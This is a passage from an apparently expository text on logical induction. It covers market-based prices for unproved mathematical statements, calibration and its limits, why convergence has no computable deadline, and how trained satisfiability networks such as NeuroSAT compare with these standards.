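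The theorems proved so far leave open many possible values for a trader's holdings, depending on which unproved statements are true. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the statement is proved. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no fast trader can exploit.

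A single trade on F and its branch earns only 15 cents, so a logical inductor can contradict itself about any particular formula, or even about a million of them. But if a fast algorithm could list an endless series of formulas in which contradictions of at least some fixed size kept occurring, a trader could profit from each one and make an unlimited total profit. A logical inductor rules this out, so the contradictions in any such list must eventually shrink towards zero.

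Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such prices. It enumerates the fast traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders, with less weight on traders later in the list. It then sets the day's prices so that the combined order can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. These prices exist because each order must change continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a statement at 30 cents but sell it at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

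The calibration property applies to an endless list of statements that a fast algorithm can write out and that are all eventually proved or disproved. Among the statements given a probability near 80 percent when their turn in the list comes, the share that is true, if it approaches a limit, approaches about 80 percent.

The running fraction of statements that are true sometimes has no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own very distant digit of π, and every statement in the block is true if that digit is even and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should assign each statement a probability of 50 percent. But every block after the first is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so almost all the statements so far may be true after one block and most of them false after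 the next. A benchmark with many near-copies of a few formulas could similarly make a good predictor look badly calibrated.

Some statements look random to all the traders. If 10 percent of the statements in a list are true, and no trader can pick out a part of the list where the share differs, even by using the market's prices, then the prices approach 10 percent. Claims that very distant digits of π are 7s should behave this way, if those digits are as unpredictable as they seem. When there is a pattern, the prices come to reflect it. If a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, then for large n the prices of the three outputs for input n add up to nearly 1 by day n, long before anyone can finish running the program.

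"Eventually" allows any delay. A logical inductor could post nonsense prices for the first billion days, because a trader's profit over a fixed number of days is limited. There is also no general way to calculate when the prices become good. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any level below 100 percent, a deadline after which the price must stay above that level if the statement is provable. We could then search for a proof of a statement while checking its price after each deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable statement eventually stays below some level under 100 percent, so the check would find a price that is too low. Either the proof search or the price check would always finish, which would decide whether the statement is provable. As with the halting problem, no algorithm can do this for every statement.

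For a satisfiability claim, we can at least calculate how long it would take to try every assignment. But a guarantee that applies only after that much time is useless to someone who wanted to predict the answer without a search. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### What a trained network approximates

The table compares the standards, with multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability in one row because they are so closely related.

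| Standard | What is fixed | Adversary | Guarantee | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch consistency | One formula and its branches | A bettor who knows how they are linked | No sure loss from those links | Immediately |
| Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability | A distribution and a class of tests | Any test in the class | Forecasts that pass each test up to a chosen error | After a limited number of corrections |
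| Optimal estimators | A distribution for each input size | Every fast algorithm | Squared error negligibly above the minimum | As inputs grow |
| Logical induction | A process that proves theorems | Every fast trader | No unlimited profit at limited risk | In the limit, with no computable deadline in general |

Training comes closest to the second and third rows. One could measure how far a satisfiability network falls short of multicalibration by fitting a small decision tree to its errors on labelled formulas. If the tree can also predict the errors on new formulas, the network is miscalibrated on a group defined by the tree, and correcting the forecasts for that group would improve the Brier score.

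Ordinary training does not compare a formula with its branches. A penalty for each violation of the bounds would add this comparison, even on unlabelled formulas. Training would still need a score based on the true answers, because a constant forecast of 0.5 satisfies the bounds unless a branch is simple enough to settle by inspection.

Trained networks are not designed for logical induction. A network such as NeuroSAT accepts only formulas in clause form, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in its language. The network's weights also stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from formulas that solvers settle later unless someone retrains it. Its advantage is that a thousand labelled formulas are enough to measure how good its current forecasts are, at least for formulas from the same source.
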